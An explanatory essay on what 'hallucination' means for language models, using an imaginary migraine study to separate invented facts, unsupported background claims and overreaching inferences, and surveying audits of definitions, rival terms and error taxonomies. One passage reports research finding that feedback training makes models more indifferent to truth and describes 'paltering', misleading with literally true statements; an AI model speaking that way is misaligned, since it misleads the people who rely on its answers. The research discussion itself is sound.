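# Hallucination and unsupported inference in language models: what the terms mean, how outputs are classified, and whether the categories differ

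## Truth, support and inference: the distinctions the rest depends on

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions, summarise documents and write reports. Some of what they write has no basis. A model may cite a court case that never took place, or give a date that appears in none of the documents it received. It may also draw a conclusion from a real finding that is too weak to support it. People often call both kinds of error "hallucination", a word with no agreed definition. It is hard to discuss whether the two belong in the same category without some older distinctions from logic, which a small example can introduce.

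Suppose that a user gives a model this text and asks for a summary:

> In a 2025 study at one hospital, 14 of 20 adults with migraine had fewer attacks while taking drug D.

The study had no comparison group, meaning no similar patients who went without the drug. (Study and drug are both imaginary.) The model might produce any of these statements:

- (A) 70% of participants had fewer attacks.
- (B) Six of the 20 had fewer attacks.
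- (C) The drug was licensed in Canada in 2024.
- (D) Migraine is more common in women than in men.
- (E) Most adults with migraine have fewer attacks on drug D.
- (F) The drug caused the improvement.

Each is a claim, a statement that a reader can check separately. The sentence about the study is the source, the text that the model received and is supposed to rely on.

### Truth and support

Statement D is true, but the source neither supports nor contradicts it, since the sentence about the 20 adults does not mention anyone's sex. A reader who asked for a summary of the study would get a correct fact that did not come from the study. Conversely, if the hospital miscounted and only 11 patients improved, statement A is false, but the source supports it just as well.

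Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, separate these questions by using "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the facts, by which they mean knowledge about the world. They note that some researchers take the source itself as the standard of fact, which makes the two words mean the same thing. On that usage, D would fail a test of factuality even though it is true.

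Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, test whether a source supports a claim by asking whether a reader would affirm the claim with "According to" and the source's name in front of it. "According to the study, 70% of participants had fewer attacks" passes this test, but "According to the study, migraine is more common in women than in men" does not. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether the claim is true, and they leave source quality to a separate measure.

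The test works only on a claim whose meaning is complete. In their example, a chatbot answers a question about the musician George Harrison with "he was 25 years old", which nobody can compare with a source without knowing who "he" is and what date the answer refers to. Likewise, A can be tested only if "participants" is read as the 20 adults in this study, and the fewer attacks as those they had while taking drug D.

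Philosophers make the same distinction when they assess arguments. According to the Encyclopedia of American Philosophy's *Logic* (2006), the quality of an argument depends on whether its premises are true and on how strongly they confirm the conclusion, and logic deals only with the second.

### Entailed, contradicted, or neither

Researchers who build systems for comparing sentences usually work with three relations, which *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) defines strictly. A source entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the source is true, and contradicts it if the claim must be false whenever the source is true. Any other relation is usually labelled "neutral". Similar wording doesn't show which relation holds. For example, "She didn't promise to help him" neither entails nor contradicts "She promised not to help him", because she may have promised not to help or made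 no promise at all.

| Output | Relation to the source | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Entailed | Yes, if the source is accurate |
| B | Contradicted, if "six" means exactly six | No, if the source is accurate |
| C | Neither | The model has no basis for it |
| D | Neither | Yes |
| E | Neither | Unknown |
| F | Neither | Unknown |

A does not repeat the source's wording, but it follows from the source by arithmetic, since 14 divided by 20 is 0.7. Rashkin and colleagues allow such steps. They also show that even a simple sum can depend on other knowledge. Given running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, a reader can conclude that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes only if they know that these three films make up the trilogy.

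Whether B contradicts the source depends on how "six" is read. Fourteen participants had fewer attacks and six did not, so B contradicts the source if "six" means "exactly six", which is how ordinary readers will take it. In strict logic, though, B is true, because if 14 people had fewer attacks then six people did, just as anyone with 14 coins has six coins. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) separates what a sentence literally means from what a listener infers by assuming that the speaker is being as informative as possible. "Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo left some, yet the speaker can add "in fact, Jo ate all of it" without contradiction. Number words work in a similar way.

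Much practical work uses a looser standard than "must be true". An early definition, which Jeretič and colleagues quote, counts a claim as entailed when a typical reader of the source would infer that it is most likely true, given common background knowledge. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), people were given a description of a photo and asked to write one caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Untrained people can follow such instructions easily. But under the looser definition, a claim can count as entailed because the reader already knows it is true, even if the source doesn't support it. A reader who knows that migraine is more common in women will find D most likely true whether or not they read the source. The strict definition is therefore safer for sorting errors.

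The label also depends on the source. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, took 225 claims that earlier annotators had marked as neutral relative to a photograph's caption. They chose the claims so that the existing labels relative to the photograph itself were split evenly among entailment, contradiction and neutral. Similarly, the sentence about the study leaves C open, but a list of drugs licensed in Canada would settle it. People also don't always agree on the label. When Riedler and colleagues had five annotators judge each caption afresh, all five gave the same answer for only 105 of the 225.

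The bigger difficulty is that four of the six outputs, C, D, E and F, all count as neutral. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) describes neutral as a catch-all and splits it into two groups: claims for which a reader finds no strong reason for entailment or contradiction, and claims for which a reader finds strong reasons for both. Someone who sees both meanings of "six" could well put B in the second group, but C, D, E and F all belong in the first. C is an invented answer, a specific fact that the model supplies without any basis. D is sound background knowledge. E and F are unsupported inferences, because they start from what the study found and go further than it allows. Telling them apart from C requires asking how much support the source gives, and the three relations don't measure degrees of support.

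### Deductive and inductive inference

An inference is a step from one or more statements, the premises, to another, the conclusion. A deductive inference is valid if the conclusion cannot be false when the premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* gives the standard illustration of a valid inference: Socrates is a man, all men are mortal, therefore Socrates is mortal. The step from the source to A is also valid.

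The premises of an inductive inference make its conclusion more or less probable. If most Greeks eat olives and Socrates is a Greek, then Socrates probably eats olives, but he may not. An inductive argument is "strong" if its premises make the conclusion likely, and "cogent" if it is strong and its premises are true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* expresses the degree of support as a conditional probability:

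P[conclusion | premises] = r

Here r is a number from 0 to 1. If consistent premises entail the conclusion, r is 1, and if they contradict it, r is 0. "Neither" covers everything in between. A high r does not by itself show that the source supports the conclusion. D is highly probable given the study and general medical knowledge, but it was just as probable without the study. A source supports a claim when it entails the claim or *makes* it sufficiently probable. The probability required depends on how the claim will be used. A doctor choosing a treatment needs a higher probability than a researcher choosing what to test next.

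The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls induction "ampliative" because its conclusion always adds to what the premises contain, while a deduction only rearranges it. An inductive conclusion can therefore be false even when the reasoning is good. A competent doctor may misdiagnose a rare disease, and a sound forecast of sunshine may be followed by rain. New information can also undermine an induction. If it emerged that the hospital had enrolled only patients who had already done well on drug D, E would lose most of its support, but A would still follow.

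E is faulty because it makes an unqualified claim about most adults with migraine from 20 patients at one hospital, who may differ from other patients in age, severity or other ways. Medicine depends on drawing conclusions that go beyond the patients studied, and a more modest one, such as "some other adults with migraine would probably have fewer attacks while taking drug D", would be reasonable here.

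No formula determines when such a conclusion becomes too broad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no agreed set of rules for good induction. The strength of a generalization depends on how closely the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones in the relevant respect, not on sample size alone. If one passenger seated on a bus is moving north, so is every other seated passenger. But if the first ten passengers were all born on prime-numbered days of the month, that is no reason to expect the same of the eleventh. The source contains no information about how closely migraine patients elsewhere resemble the ones observed.

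F fails for another reason, which would apply even if the claim were only about these 20 people. According to *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by making its rivals less credible. The obvious rival here is that the patients would have improved anyway, since migraine comes and goes and people tend to seek treatment when it is bad. The likelihood ratio, which compares the two hypotheses, is the probability of the result if the drug works divided by its probability if the drug does nothing.

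An example with made-up rates shows how much the missing comparison group matters. Here, "the drug works" means that each patient on it has a 70% chance of improving, independently of the others. If only 30% of such patients would improve without the drug, a result of 14 in 20 is about 880 times as probable when the drug works as when it does nothing. If half would improve anyway, the ratio drops to about five. As the untreated rate approaches 70%, the ratio approaches one, where the result favours neither explanation. Without a comparison group to estimate the untreated rate, we can't tell whether the 14 improvements are strong evidence for F or almost none.

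The line between deduction and induction is less clear than these examples suggest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that textbooks draw it in incompatible ways. On one popular account, an argument is deductive if the arguer intends the premises to settle the conclusion, and inductive if the arguer intends them only to make it likely. This account is hard to apply to text from a language model, because it is doubtful that the model has any such intention. The encyclopedia suggests dropping the classification and asking directly how well the premises support the conclusion. E and F do badly by that standard, whatever one believes about the program that produced them.

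### Answering from training and answering from a source

A language model, in the strict sense, is a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). In the book's illustration, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". The program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. (The actual units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The probabilities come from training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to better predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The model answers questions because its training text contains many questions followed by answers. When it answers from training alone, it can use only what its parameters retain. When the user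 or a search program supplies a document, its text is added to the words so far and changes the probability of every word that follows.

The two situations call for different checks. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, scores them separately. One test checks whether a long answer stays within a document the model was given, and another consists of short factual questions that the model must answer without outside help. The paper uses "factuality" for both, although the document test measures what Ji and colleagues would call faithfulness.

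A reader who has the study can compare all six outputs with one sentence, but a reader without it has to look elsewhere for evidence of whether drug D has a licence in Canada. C reads fluently even though there is no evidence for it. A model given a document can also still draw on what it retains from training. Jurafsky and Martin recommend retrieved documents partly because they let the user see the passage behind an answer, but a summary of the study can still contain D, which has no passage behind it.

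## "Hallucination" and the words proposed to replace it

### How a technique became an error

"Hallucination" entered computing as the name of a useful technique. A low-resolution photograph of a face lacks fine detail, and a program can fill in plausible pixels based on other faces. The new pixels have no basis in the photograph, but adding them is the purpose of the technique. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade described it in *Hallucinating Faces* (2000). *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (natural language processing), by Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024), gives that paper as the earliest documented use of the word in machine learning, although Eric Mjolsness had already used it in a 1986 doctoral thesis.

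Later the word came to describe faults in a model's output. In a 2015 blog post, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described an early kind of language model as hallucinating web addresses that were correctly formatted but belonged to pages that did not exist. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) quotes work from 2017 on translation systems whose output was often fluent but unrelated to the sentence they were supposed to translate. Google researchers called this hallucination too.

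Karpathy compared the output with the world, where the page was missing. The translation researchers compared it with a source, so a translation could count as a hallucination even if it was true. The word therefore already had two standards, which Ji and colleagues call factuality and faithfulness, years before most people had heard it used this way.

"Hallucination" came into general use with chatbots. Meta warned in 2021 that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, newspapers began using the word, and in 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense and chose "hallucinate" as its word of the year. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination outside computer science from before ChatGPT's release.

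In May 2023 OpenAI used "hallucination" for both a "tendency to invent facts in moments of uncertainty" and a model's "logical mistakes". The first description fits statement C in the migraine example, which invents a Canadian licence for drug D. The second covers faulty reasoning, so it may fit statements E (that most adults with migraine improve on the drug) and F (that the drug caused the improvement), neither of which contains an invented fact.

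Some people still use the word approvingly. David Baker's laboratory, whose work on protein design won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, speaks of "hallucinating" proteins that do not occur in nature, though the Nobel committee avoided the word. In a survey by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, about 12% of practitioners connected hallucination with creativity.

### Three audits of the literature

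Narayanan Venkit and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of papers on language processing, for "hallucination", "fabrication" and "confabulations" in work published up to April 2024. They found 164 papers and kept the 103 that dealt with the subject in any depth. Only 44 of these defined hallucination, and only 29 followed an existing definition. But 87 of the 103 measured it, so at least 43 measured hallucination without defining it. The papers that relied on statistical measures used 25 different ones.

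The team also broke the definitions down into attributes, such as contradicting the source, conflicting with real-world facts or showing no sign of doubt, and counted 31 combinations. Some of the differences depend on the task. Papers on translation were mostly concerned with output that has no counterpart in the source, while papers on chatbots were concerned with whether output agreed with both the earlier conversation and the world. The figure of 31 is less firm than the count of 44 papers with a definition, because it depends on how finely one divides the attributes, and some of the divisions are odd. The audit's glossary, for example, explains "fluency" as errors of grammar and meaning, whereas most writers think a hallucination is hard to notice because the prose around it is fluent.

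The same team surveyed 171 people, about three quarters of them academics, whom they reached by email, through social media and at 15 randomly chosen American universities. More than 92% saw hallucination as a weakness of language models, but their definitions of it fell into 12 groups. When asked about other names, 54% preferred "hallucination" or had no better alternative. "Among the remaining responses", the paper reports, 40.46% named "fabrication", which, read literally, is about 18% of all respondents. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, instead cite 40.46% as the share of researchers who prefer the word.

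Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases, several of them medical, for work from January 2013 to October 2023. From 3,753 records they extracted 333 definitions, some of which the papers had borrowed from one another. They found no consistent meaning, even within a single field. For example, one paper on translation describes hallucinated output as "fluent but inadequate", while another paper describes it as "fluent but irrelevant". Only the first description could cover a poor translation of the right sentence. The team used ChatGPT to summarise the definitions for each field, so the summaries are weaker evidence than the definitions themselves.

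The audit by Kim and colleagues, from October 2026, is narrower but classifies each paper more precisely. They took the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 and sorted them into four groups by definition. The table applies each definition to three of the statements about drug D, assuming C is false.

| What counts as hallucination | Share of the 91 papers | C, the Canadian licence | C with "I'm not sure, but" in front | D, migraine is more common in women | E, most adults with migraine improve |
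|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement made with confidence | 35% | Yes | No | No | Only if false |
| Any false statement | 40% | Yes | Yes | No | Only if false |
| Output unfaithful to the source | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4% | No | No | No | No |

Two careful teams could therefore read the same summary and disagree about which sentences to count. E's fault is that it generalises too far from the study, but none of the definitions counts it for that reason. Under the first two, E counts only if it is false. Under the third, it counts for the same reason as D, even though D is sound background knowledge.

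Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, before telling them anything about the study's hypotheses. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, as when a model answers "I don't know" or offers a guess as a guess, but only four said that their own work had done so. Similarly, only 23% of the 91 papers distinguish the two, even partly. Nineteen of the authors also thought it important whether a model lacks knowledge or misapplies knowledge it has.

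The sample is small, and authors who answer a survey about definitions may care about definitions more than most. A search by title also misses papers that use the terms "factuality" or "fabrication" instead. Still, a gap of 23 to four is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that the confusion persists for practical reasons. Many standard test sets mark an answer only as right or wrong, and a researcher who uses one adopts its definition.

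### Words from the clinic

Most of the proposed replacements are words for things people do, and each carries assumptions about the speaker. To lie, for comparison, is to assert something while believing the opposite, and many definitions add an intention to deceive. The liar's belief need not be correct. Someone who thinks the bank is open and tells a friend it is closed has lied, even if the bank closed an hour ago. But a person can't lie about something on which they have no belief.

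**Hallucination.** In medicine, a hallucination is a waking perception of something that is not there. The person usually believes it is real, so they are not lying when they describe it. Ji and colleagues justified borrowing the word on the grounds that a hallucination feels real but is not. With a chatbot, though, the invented text seems real to the reader, and the chatbot may not experience it at all.

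Maleki and colleagues report two objections to "hallucination" from an article by Østergaard and a co-author in the psychiatric journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. The first is that AI has no senses, and that its errors come from its data and prompts rather than from a missing stimulus. The second, which would apply even if the analogy were perfect, is that the metaphor links a machine's failures to a symptom of schizophrenia and so adds to the stigma that patients already face.

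The word "**confabulation**" is popular with people who dislike "hallucination". In Kim and colleagues' summary of the clinical literature, people with brain damage confabulate when they fill gaps in memory with false accounts that conflict with their history or present situation. A patient who cannot remember the morning might describe a trip to the office that never took place. Clinicians do not call this lying, because patients believe what they say and have no intention to deceive, though they speak confidently.

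Applying the word to a language model in this sense implies that the model produced the output because it lacks some information or can't reach it. That explanation fits C if the model retains nothing about where drug D is licensed. It fits E and F poorly, because the model was given the whole study and the fault lies in what it concludes.

In practice, writers use "confabulation" more loosely than clinicians do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the term in its 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI. Its definition covers false content that a system presents confidently, along with output that departs from the input or contradicts something the system wrote earlier. The definition doesn't require a gap in memory, so it would include Statement B, that only six patients improved, even though the correct number was in the prompt. Kim and colleagues stay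 closer to the clinical meaning. They use the word only for errors that persist however the user phrases the question, which they take as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge or can't access it.

Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) use "confabulation" in yet another sense in *ReFACT*, to mean scientific text that is fluent, plausible and false. *ReFACT* is a set of 1,001 questions and answers for testing whether models can spot scientific errors. To make it, the researchers collected highly rated answers from a science forum on Reddit and had a language model corrupt them, either by reversing a statement or by swapping one term for another, such as "your RNA" for "your DNA". Human annotators then kept the altered answers that were coherent and wrong.

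Wang and colleagues write that they are following clinical usage, but their use of "confabulation" has little in common with it, because the errors in *ReFACT* don't come from memory loss and the researchers inserted them deliberately. Confabulation in this sense is a property of the text, regardless of what produced it. A model's score on *ReFACT* measures how well it finds inserted errors, which may differ from the errors models make unprompted.

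**Delusion.** A delusion is a firmly held false belief that resists evidence. Like a hallucinating patient, a deluded one is sincere. The word is rarer in AI, and one paper in the collection by Maleki and colleagues uses it for any false response, which drops the requirement that the belief resist evidence. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega and colleagues, 2021) defines it more precisely: a program has a delusion when it treats its own earlier output as evidence about the world. Suppose a model writes that drug D has a Canadian licence, then infers from its own sentence that regulators must have found the drug safe. The first statement is an invented answer, and treating it as evidence leads the model to the second, which is an unsupported inference.

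### Fabrication and mirage

"Fabrication" lacks the medical associations, but of the terms in this section it comes closest to an accusation of lying. One academic who answered the survey by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues preferred it because "hallucination" makes AI sound like a human being with senses. Another rejected it because it suggests that the falsehood is intentional, and chose "confabulation" instead. Both objections are reasonable. "To fabricate" can simply mean to make, but a scientist who fabricates data and publishes them as real is lying.

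Apart from its implication of intent, "fabrication" fits invented answers well, such as a citation of a nonexistent court case. It does not fit E or F, which are based only on a real study. Perhaps for this reason, Maleki and colleagues recommend it together with "stochastic parroting" and "hasty generalisation". "Stochastic parroting" means repeating patterns from the training data without understanding them. It is a theory of how models produce text, so if it applies at all, it applies to correct answers too. "Hasty generalisation", a suggestion from the *Schizophrenia Bulletin* article, means drawing too strong a conclusion from too little data. Maleki and colleagues note that this term begins to separate inferences from stated facts. Among the alternatives they collected, only "hasty generalisation" and its companion terms, "false analogy" and "false dilemma", name a fault in reasoning.

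Anna Mills and Nate Angell proposed "mirage" in *Are We Tripping?* (2025). A mirage is a real optical effect that anyone in the right place will see, and a traveller errs by taking it for water. Similarly, a false answer is the predictable product of the training data and the rules built into the system, and readers err by accepting it without checking. The term also avoids the question of lying, because a mirage has no speaker. It is a good reminder to check, but it attributes too much of the error to the reader, since a user who asks for a summary and is told that six patients improved has not misread anything.

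### The case for "bullshit"

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses "bullshit" as a technical term for statements made without caring what the truth is. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it. A job applicant who has never considered whether they like spreadsheets, but claims to love them because the interviewer seems to want to hear it, is bullshitting, even if the claim happens to be true.

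Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), a paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. They restated it for a wider audience in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. To speak without caring whether what one says is true is to bullshit.
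2. A language model produces text by predicting likely words, and nothing in the process checks whether the text is true.
3. A program that works in this way cannot care about truth, and so does not care about it.
4. Its output is therefore bullshit, whether it is true or false.

Hicks and colleagues also argue against the term "hallucination". When Macbeth sees a dagger that isn't there, his sight, which normally shows him the world, has failed. They hold that a chatbot doesn't perceive the world in the first place. It produces true and false sentences in the same way, so describing only the false ones as a malfunction is misleading.

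The journal paper refines the definition in the first premise by distinguishing "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. Hicks and colleagues argue that chatbot output is at least soft bullshit, so they don't have to show that a program has intentions.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute on the facts. It fairly describes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. But developers then adjust the model with human feedback, and *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) lists factual accuracy among the aims of that stage. There is also evidence that models have some internal signal of what information they have. Kim and colleagues found that methods that read a model's internal states caught its most persistent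 errors better than methods that look for expressions of doubt in its answers. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that the company's model Claude has internal circuits that block an answer by default and switch off when the question concerns something familiar. Invented answers appeared when the circuits switched off too easily, for instance because the model recognised a person's name but had little information about the person.

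A signal related to truth sometimes determines whether the model answers at all, so it is too strong to claim that nothing in the process bears on truth. This does not make the model a truth-teller or a liar, because by Frankfurt's standard a person who has the facts available and talks without consulting them is still a bullshitter.

The third premise moves from "cannot care" to "does not care". A weather vane can't care about truth either, but nobody calls its readings bullshit. Rejecting that comparison requires treating the chatbot's text as something like speech, and Hicks and colleagues concede in Scientific American that the idea of ChatGPT conversing with us may be "a bit of a pretense". Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (2023) had already suggested looking for the intent in the people who build the program. On this account, an algorithm bullshits if its designers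 make it impressive or persuasive without taking care that its output is true. It is more plausible to attribute indifference to designers than to a program, but the conclusion then depends on what a given company did. The charge would apply less, if at all, to a developer who works hard on accuracy.

Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is of little use for sorting errors, because "bullshit" then applies equally to all six statements about drug D and can't help a reader decide which to believe. Statement A, that 70% of the participants had fewer attacks, follows from the study by arithmetic, but by this argument it is bullshit just as much as the invented licence. Hicks and colleagues accept that consequence, since they are describing how the text is produced.

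Liang, Hu and colleagues tried to make the idea measurable in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). Their Bullshit Index is

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation, over many statements, between the probability that a model gives to a statement in a multiple-choice test and whether it asserts the statement to a user. If a model asserts what it rates as likely, r is close to 1 and the index close to 0. A consistent liar would assert what it rates as unlikely. Then r is close to −1, and the index is again close to 0, because a liar's statements depend on the truth as the liar sees it. The index approaches 1 only when the assertions have no relation to the ratings, which is what Frankfurt meant by indifference.

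They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made bullshit much worse. If that is right, indifference to truth comes in degrees and depends on a model's training. But the third premise applies equally to every program that predicts words. The measurement also assumes that a model has something like beliefs, which its assertions can match or ignore, and Hicks and colleagues doubt that it does.

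Liang and colleagues also distinguish four forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Statement A could be paltering if a salesman used it without mentioning that there were only 20 patients and no comparison group, even though it would pass a check against the source.

### Doing without mental words

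Pantsar and Fabry reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit". They start from a theory by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, in which a metaphor maps features of something familiar onto something less familiar. It succeeds if the familiar thing helps us understand the other. Pantsar and Fabry add three ways a metaphor can fail. The two things may be too different, as in "snakes are just big worms", which leaves out that a snake can kill. People may not have worked out which features correspond, which is their complaint about "mathematics is poetry". Or the supposedly familiar thing may itself be obscure, as in "life is hell".

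These are useful tests. "Hallucination" does poorly on the first, since a program that processes only text perceives nothing. "Confabulation" does poorly on the second, because it is unclear what in a model corresponds to a patient's lost memory. The rephrasing test by Kim and colleagues can be read as an answer to that objection, because it gives a criterion for missing knowledge in a model and so turns a loose comparison into a claim that can be checked. A metaphor that fails now may become usable if someone supplies such a criterion.

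Pantsar and Fabry speak of "mistakes" or, more exactly, "issues" instead of the three words. A bug is a case where software doesn't run as its programmers intended, but a false answer usually comes from a program that is running as intended, because its builders designed it to be right most of the time. Pantsar and Fabry deal only with factually incorrect output, which excludes true statements that have no support, such as D in a summary of the study, and rash conclusions that happen to be correct.

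Some critics object even to "mistake". Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, deny that AI can make mistakes or make up facts, since both expressions imply a mind that could have done otherwise. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 that a programmer who names a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone is still convinced. Bender and Inie's follow-up guide to less humanising language, published in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 in June 2026, suggests "undesirable output" in place of "hallucination".

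The phrase "undesirable output" implies nothing about belief, memory, perception or intent, which makes it very different from "lie". It also conveys very little. Pantsar and Fabry distinguish garbled language, factual errors and offensive content as separate ways for a chatbot to go wrong, but all three are undesirable output, and so is a correct answer that is too long. The phrase also doesn't specify who finds the output undesirable. One reader of the drug summary might welcome the background fact about women and migraine, while another wants only what the study found.

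Computing is full of words that once described people or animals, such as "memory" and "bugs", and hardly anyone takes them literally. Pantsar and Fabry themselves think that few people who write about hallucinating chatbots mean that the chatbots really hallucinate. "Hallucination" is a more serious worry than "memory" or "bugs", though, because a chatbot writes in the first person and converses with users, which gives them more reason to take the metaphor literally. Experiments would be needed to find out how many do.

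### What depends on the choice

Critics most often warn that the word "hallucination" could misplace blame. In Scientific American, Hicks and colleagues argue that treating a program as an agent may shift responsibility away from the people who build and use it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* likewise warns that such language can lead people to see AI systems as independent decision-makers. Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility in this way after a chatbot on its website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. The case shows that the concern is realistic, but also that a tribunal can assign responsibility without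 settling what to call the error. Replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit" would not obviously help, because that word also implies an agent, and one who deserves blame. Undark avoids this problem by applying the word to the designers.

The evidence on public understanding is mostly indirect. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) reviews user studies that link humanlike perceptions of AI to misplaced trust and inflated expectations, in some cases among experts as well as novices. Much of this work concerns features such as an assistant's name or simulated personality, and it doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot less if newspapers wrote "fabrication" instead of "hallucination". Bender and Inie cite more relevant research, which found that people associate the label "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than "decision support systems"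 or "sophisticated statistical models". A label can therefore change expectations, but testing whether the name of an error does so would require a similar comparison.

The choice of word matters for research because each word brings a definition and a theory of what causes the errors. Brookings notes that "hallucination", as people commonly use it, covers problems as different as missing source material, unclear prompts and tampering with the training data. A single rate for all of them doesn't show which one to fix. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers, and 15% of them concluded that fully correcting the errors would take outside knowledge or retraining. Most of these (11% of the 91) had never checked whether rephrasing the question would remove the errors.

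A researcher who thinks of every bad output as a confabulation will look for missing facts. That is the right approach for the invented licence, but not for the claim that drug D caused the improvement. The study had no comparison group, so no search could retrieve one, and the model should have drawn a weaker conclusion.

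## Errors sorted by what the output conflicts with

Most classifications of hallucination sort errors by whether the output conflicts with the document the model received, the facts, the training data or the model's own earlier sentences. Researchers first compared outputs with the document, because early systems mostly summarised or translated one. They added other standards when people started asking models questions without supplying any text.

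### Conflict with a source

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) examined 500 BBC news articles and one-sentence summaries of each, written by four programs and by BBC journalists. Three trained annotators marked each part of a summary that the article did not support, labelling it "intrinsic" if it misused material from the article and "extrinsic" if it brought in material from elsewhere.

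One article reported that Zac Goldsmith would be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One program's summary called Khan a "former London mayor". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, even though it doesn't rule out that Khan had served an earlier term. Another program correctly dated the election to 2016, which is extrinsic because the article doesn't give the year.

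In their 2022 survey, Ji and colleagues kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defined them differently. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output is neither supported nor contradicted by it. If a source says that regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has started trials of a Covid vaccine, which the source doesn't mention, the addition is extrinsic. The claim about Khan, intrinsic under the earlier definition, is extrinsic under this one. Ji and colleagues present their categories as following earlier work, including that of Maynez and colleagues. Later surveys mostly repeat Ji and colleagues' definitions.

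Maynez and colleagues found extrinsic material in 73% of the journalists' summaries and 63% to 72% of the programs', so its presence does not show that a summary is bad. The journalists' summaries were the opening sentences of BBC articles, which often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Intrinsic errors were rarer and distinguished the journalists from the programs more clearly, appearing in 7% of the journalists' summaries and 17% to 20% of the programs'.

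The programs' additions were also much less reliable. Even for the most faithful program, only about a tenth of the summaries with hallucinations were judged true by all three annotators. That figure understates how many additions were correct, because the annotators judged each summary as a whole. A summary that correctly added "2016" was not counted as true if it also named a member of parliament who doesn't exist.

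### Conflict with the world

Chatbot users usually ask questions without attaching a document, so there is no source to contradict. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, therefore judge output against real-world facts as well as against the user's input. They call output that conflicts with those facts, or that nobody can verify, a "factuality hallucination", and output that departs from what the user supplied or asked for a "faithfulness hallucination". This division is still in use, for example in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

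Factuality hallucinations include contradictions, such as crediting Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone, and fabrications, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Huang and colleagues also count "overclaims" as fabrications, such as the statement that the tower is widely seen as the start of the global green architecture movement.

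Faithfulness hallucinations include answering a question that the user wanted translated, and placing the Nile's origin in mountain ranges when the supplied text places it in the Great Lakes region. They also include contradictions within the model's reasoning.

The survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2023) classifies hallucinations as input-conflicting, context-conflicting or fact-conflicting. The "context" is what the model itself has already written. *Drowzee* (2024) gives the example of a model that mixes up two people partway through a conversation about them.

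The labels are easy to confuse because papers use "context" differently. Huang and colleagues use "context inconsistency" for a conflict with text that the user supplied, which Zhang and colleagues would call "input-conflicting". *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) uses the same three labels as Zhang and colleagues, but defines "context-conflicting" as contradicting information from the user. Two papers can therefore report rates of "context" errors that measure different kinds of error.

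### Conflict with the training data

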